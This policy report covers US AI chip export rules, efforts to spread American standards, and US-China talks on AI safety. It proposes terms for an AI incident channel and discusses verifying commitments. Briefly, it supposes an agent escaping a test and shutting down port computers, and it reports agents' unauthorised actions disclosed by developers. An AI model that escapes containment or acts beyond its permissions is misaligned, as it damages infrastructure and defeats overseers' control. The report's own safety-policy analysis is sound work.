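On 16 November, Commerce's export-licensing bureau (BIS) released a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the bureau attributing the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, another sign of how much authority Commerce has lost.

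An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China, Russia and Iran. An Nvidia H100 chip counts for about 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several linked data centres.

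BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them (National Law Review, 2026). If the operator won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead. Obligations can also arise after the sale. For example, a data centre in Malaysia that bought its chips lawfully needs permission if it starts renting too much of their capacity to a Chinese company.

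Setting conditions on chip exports is probably the most effective way for the United States to spread a standard. Data centres around the world that want American chips will have to adopt American customer checks, even if their governments sign no agreement. But the checks concern who uses the computing power, so a customer from an allied country could train a dangerous model without breaking the rule.

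The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because American officials see a higher risk that someone will divert them. Singapore had helped found Pax Silica, and the State Department had announced Singapore's signature of the San Francisco Declaration the day before. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed. An American cloud company in Singapore can therefore get chips more easily than a Singaporean competitor, which makes the rule look partly like a commercial measure.

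American licensing decisions may make foreign operators less willing to cooperate. By May 2026, Commerce had approved exports of 879,868 Nvidia H200 and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Approvals don't always lead to sales, and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped these shipments. Even so, a Malaysian operator could reasonably ask why it should investigate customers that Washington had been willing to let buy chips directly.

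BIS used the same rule to repeal the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. This compute threshold was crude, but developers and foreign governments could have worked out in advance which models it covered.

### The argument over adoption

The administration argues that countries will come to share American norms faster by using American technology than through negotiation. The Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) presented the export programme as a way to build the world's AI on American technology, standards and values. Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, wants American-led systems to be "the global default", as he put it at the Hudson Institute in January.

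Commerce's approach has the advantage of speed. Commerce took seven and a half months to go from its call for proposals to a list of 33 packages, while ISO/IEC 42001 took almost 40 months to write. The comparison overstates this advantage, though, because a list of packages for sale is not yet an adopted standard.

Supporters can also point out that partners keep a choice. A foreign buyer can reject every American package or buy only some of the layers, and the EU joined Pax Silica without giving up the AI Act. According to Brussels Report (2026), Helberg offers "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative to "digital sovereignty", the idea that a country should control its own digital systems. He argues that countries seeking full control would waste money building the same things as each other.

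Dependence on American suppliers is the critics' strongest objection, and the June ban is their best evidence. A government that had built its public services on Fable would have lost those services for more than two weeks because of a decision it had no say in. A government's freedom to choose its supplier is also worth less once switching would take years.

Some critics also fear weaker protection for the public. The June statement commits its signatories to support a "pro-growth regulatory environment" but sets no minimum level of safety. It isn't binding, so a signatory can still pass a strict law, but American officials could quote the statement against that law.

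Local opposition can also become a problem. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) describes large protests in the Philippines against a planned Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

Pressure can also provoke retaliation. A 2023 law allows the EU to restrict trade, investment and access to public contracts when another country tries to coerce it. Reuters found that European efforts to control data had accelerated as tensions with Washington grew. If that continues, American pressure could speed up the laws it was meant to prevent.

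### How to recognise an adopted safety standard

The useful test of whether a country has adopted an American safety standard is what the buyer would require from a non-American supplier. Sales figures can't show adoption. In the Kenyan example, an observer might find any of the following.

| Evidence | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The government buys an American package | It has American equipment |
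| The contract requires the supplier to meet SP 800-53B | It has adopted a US security standard for one purchase |
| Every bidder, including Chinese and European ones, must pass a safety test based on NIST's methods | It has adopted a US safety standard |
| Officials reject an American model that fails the test | It enforces the standard |

The GDPR is an example of wider adoption. Brazil modelled much of its 2018 data protection law on the GDPR and applied its own law to companies from every country, although it had no need to buy European equipment.

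The 33 designations aren't evidence of foreign demand for American standards, because a consortium can apply without a buyer. G42's proposal is better evidence, since a foreign company chose to build on an American standard, but it concerns security and chips that Washington already controls. Since 30 November, companies have been able to apply for support for specific deals abroad. The contracts for those deals will name the buyers, so they may be the first to show whether a foreign government has asked for an American safety test as well as American chips.

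## Agreeing on safety measures with China

Access to American chips and markets gives Washington leverage over Kenya or Malaysia, but much less over China, which builds its own capable models. The two governments sit on the same standards committees, but they have no common risk framework, and China doesn't belong to the Network. Each suspects the other of using safety as an excuse to hold it back. They still talk because a model from either country could do serious harm in the other.

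### The Geneva talks of 2024

At a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that their officials should discuss the risks of AI. The officials met once, for seven hours in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to The White House (2024), Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led an American team that included Commerce officials. Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024) reports that Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US AI Safety Institute, gave a long presentation on evaluating and monitoring models. The Chinese delegation raised export controls and American limits on investment. The talks produced no agreement and no date for another meeting.

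Center's explanation, given in an NPR interview transcribed in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), was that the Americans took the task seriously, while the Chinese were courteous but "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". Four people who attended gave a similar account in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), saying that the Chinese officials dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic.

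Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese foreign policy experts. That is broadly right, although China's science and industry ministries also sent people.

The Americans came to discuss how to test models. China's own summary, reproduced in the Commercial Times' *陸美首次AI對話5／14日內瓦舉行*, describes different priorities. China wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, offered to work with the United States and others on widely accepted standards, and protested against American restrictions, including those on chips. Center takes these priorities as a sign that China lacks interest in safety. A Chinese official could reply that Washington announced steep new tariffs on Chinese goods on the day of the meeting.

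In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue but found little interest.

### Three summits in 2026

The administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026 because the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the US and Chinese governments. At their Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to keep advanced models away from non-state actors.

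In September, when Xi visited Washington, he and Trump set up the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet in which the White House promised another exchange by November. The Greek site InfoCom pointed out that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover, or what each side would disclose.

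In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The White House had not published a summary by the next day, so the American account comes from remarks by Trump and Bessent, reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account.

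| Subject | American remarks | Chinese summary |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | A human must be involved in any major military operation | AI should always remain under human control; no mention of the military |
| Safety rules | "Minimum guardrails", without details | More communication and coordination on AI's safety risks |
| Incident channel | No launch announced | No mention |
| Sharing test methods | No result announced | No mention |

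Bessent presented the military point as a major achievement. But the Chinese text contains only a general phrase about human control, so Beijing could later deny having promised anything about weapons. Neither account describes a separate meeting of experts.

The two governments have also made little progress on terminology. In July the consultant Paul Triolo expected them to start by agreeing on what a frontier model is, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. In September they agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". BigGo Finance reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in November without discussing its definition.

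The incident channel was not operating in mid-November, and neither government had announced its launch by 5 December. Trump and Xi could set a start date at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). But trade is likely to take up much of their time. AsiaOne expects the meeting to deal with unfinished tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce, which expires on 10 January.

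### Why the Treasury leads

Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House led the 2024 talks, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads this time. He already runs the trade talks with Beijing, and the AI dialogue grew out of the same summits. He had also warned that criminals could use AI to attack American banks. Trump's June order gave the Treasury a leading role in testing AI models for hacking ability, while the State Department had lost its digital bureau the year before.

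A negotiator who has the president's confidence can get decisions quickly, but here the same person negotiates both tariffs and safety. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, argues that negotiators must insulate safety talks from the economic contest, which is hard if Bessent is responsible for both.

State is still useful because it must authorise any binding agreement and because it runs a 24-hour centre that has exchanged military notices with Moscow since 1988. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use that link for cyber incidents too. Commerce has the testing experts at CAISI, who would have to do much of the work if the United States and China exchanged test methods.

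Commerce also enforces the chip controls, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has been at odds with Bessent over them. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes the economist Guo Shan, who thinks Beijing sees the infighting and doesn't know whom to talk to. Bessent has since played down the disagreement.

### What an incident notice would need

Suppose an agent built on a developer's language model escapes from a test in California and starts shutting down computers at the port of Shanghai. Chinese engineers would see an attack coming from American IP addresses. A warning from the US government could prevent retaliation, but only if officials had settled five things beforehand.

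This channel needs its own definition of an AI incident, because existing definitions differ too much to borrow one. The definition should cover an AI system from one country that is causing serious damage in the other without orders from its own government. Why the system is causing damage matters less, so the definition should include an agent that criminals have hijacked. Theft of a model's weights is a poor candidate for inclusion, because Washington would be unlikely to report a theft to Beijing if it suspected Chinese spies.

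Four American developers disclosed about 30 unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026. If officials passed on every such case, the channel would carry almost two notices a week from the American side alone, and recipients could miss an urgent one. A sensible threshold for sending a notice would be damage to critical infrastructure, or any event that the other side could mistake for an attack.

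The United States and China could agree to send each other a short warning within an hour of a serious AI incident and give details later. China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within an hour since November 2025. The 72 hours that New York gives AI developers to report incidents would be far too slow, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed a simulated attack on a company in about five hours. However, the American government may not learn of an incident in time to warn China, because no federal law requires developers to report one to it.

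Each side needs a named office as its contact, with technical staff on duty day and night, and the two offices should hold regular test calls. Even on a working line, a call may go unanswered. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, notes that unrelated disputes have derailed earlier efforts with China.

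**Protection against misuse.** A government might launch a real attack and then send a notice falsely blaming a runaway agent. DefenseScoop (2024) describes unofficial talks at which American and Chinese experts rehearsed a similar problem. In one scenario, a weapon killed a foreign pilot, and the country responsible had to show that an algorithm had gone wrong and the attack was not deliberate. Logs could help prove this but might also reveal secrets. The government sending the notice could instead send a cryptographic fingerprint of the logs, a short code that would expose any later change to them, and decide afterwards how much of the logs to show.

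The receiver could misuse a notice as well. If Washington described the software flaw the agent exploited, Chinese hackers might use it before American companies could fix it. Since 2021, China has required companies to report such flaws to the government within 48 hours, which makes American officials especially wary. The first notice should therefore describe the damage and how to stop it, but not the method of attack. The two sides should also agree that sending a notice is not an admission of legal responsibility, or neither will send one.

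### China's proposals for governing AI

China presents unequal access to AI as a governance problem in its own right. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 holds that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. It opposes exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies or sanctions to hold other countries back, and it supports an international body under the UN. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity.

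A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, with headquarters in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). The United States did not sign. That month, Xi called for AI to remain under human control but opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase Chinese officials often use to criticize export controls.

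This offer should appeal to governments that Western groups leave out. It also serves China's interests, much as Washington's export programme serves American ones. Center suspects that China will promote its models around the world without saying much about their safety. The research group Concordia AI found some evidence for this. Only five of China's ten leading model developers had reported safety test results with any release over the previous year, according to the Korea Times opinion article. However, Concordia also found that China's monthly output of papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026.

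American officials reject a world body, and China has no seat in the Network or Pax Silica. Both governments joined a G20 ministers' statement on innovation and emerging technology in September. But their bilateral dialogue is the most realistic forum for discussing dangerous capabilities.

### Checking a rival's promises

The Center advises American negotiators to have a way to "test, press and verify" any agreement with China. Some promises are much easier to check than others.

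Test results are among the easiest things to share, at least for the United States, because most Chinese developers publish their models' weights. CAISI and the British institute published their findings on Kimi K3 a week after its release. Chinese institutes can't do the same with closed American models, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. The two governments could get around this by testing the same open-weight model and exchanging scores, as three members of the Network did with Llama in 2024. Each would learn how well the other's laboratory tests models, without revealing anything about its own secret models.

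A promise to slow down the training of new models would be much harder to verify. Take the developer's model, which needed about 5 × 10^25 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice a training run might achieve 40% of that. With 16,000 chips, the run would take

5 × 10^25 ÷ (16,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 7.8 million seconds, or about 90 days.

At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the run would draw about 22 megawatts. The largest data centres use many times that, so satellite images could show the building but not whether part of it was being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the chips or to records of their use, which neither government has shown any sign of allowing.

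The promise on military decisions is probably the hardest to check. An outsider can't see whether an officer approved a strike, and a software update could remove the need for approval overnight.

In 2015 Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. American security firms could partly check compliance by watching for break-ins. They reported fewer break-ins, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. Monitoring did not prevent violations, but Washington could use it to learn when to stop relying on the agreement.

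### The strain from chip controls

The November rule on remote access to American chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures. In October 2025, after an earlier extension of American export restrictions, China imposed broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers of electronics and weapons need. Guo told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely since the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China.

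Many American experts want to keep chips out of the safety talks. Singer rejects any deal that would relax US chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who favours tighter controls, believes such controls don't rule out cooperation on safety, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

China has not accepted this separation. Beijing sees American limits on its computing power and American proposals to limit dangerous models as the same demand. Sullivan said Chinese officials "naturally view" American proposals for restrictions as a trap. Chip controls have made agreement harder, but so far they haven't ended discussions. China attended the Geneva talks on the day of the new tariffs, and it welcomed Trump two days after Washington announced the chip rule.

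### Narrow talks, broad commitments or none

MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models for a few dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Neither side would have to give anything up in return. The two governments would not bargain over Chinese open-weight models, since China would see pressure to restrict them as an attempt to weaken its companies. Singer supports similar talks but would keep some methods secret, including the prompts that testers use to extract sensitive data from a model.

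Critics can fairly say this approach is slow. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) estimates that models' abilities double every four months. At that rate, their abilities would grow eightfold in a year, while officials were still building working relationships.

The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss how fast to develop AI. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal that would leave it permanently in second place, and wants Washington to threaten China's trade to secure a mutual deal. But China has already shown that it can retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. Even if the threat worked, neither government could yet verify that the other was keeping the deal.

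Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner and that a channel for talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. This is a good reason to keep American model weights and detailed attack methods out of the talks, but a weaker reason to oppose accident warnings, which need to contain neither. Without talks, each government would also have to guess whether damage from the other's models was deliberate.

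Narrow cooperation is the best place to start because it requires the least trust and gives each side something it can check. It has produced little so far. The governments have held summits and named a dialogue but have not reported exchanging any test methods. A test call on the incident channel would take almost no effort and would show whether anyone in Beijing or Washington is assigned to answer.
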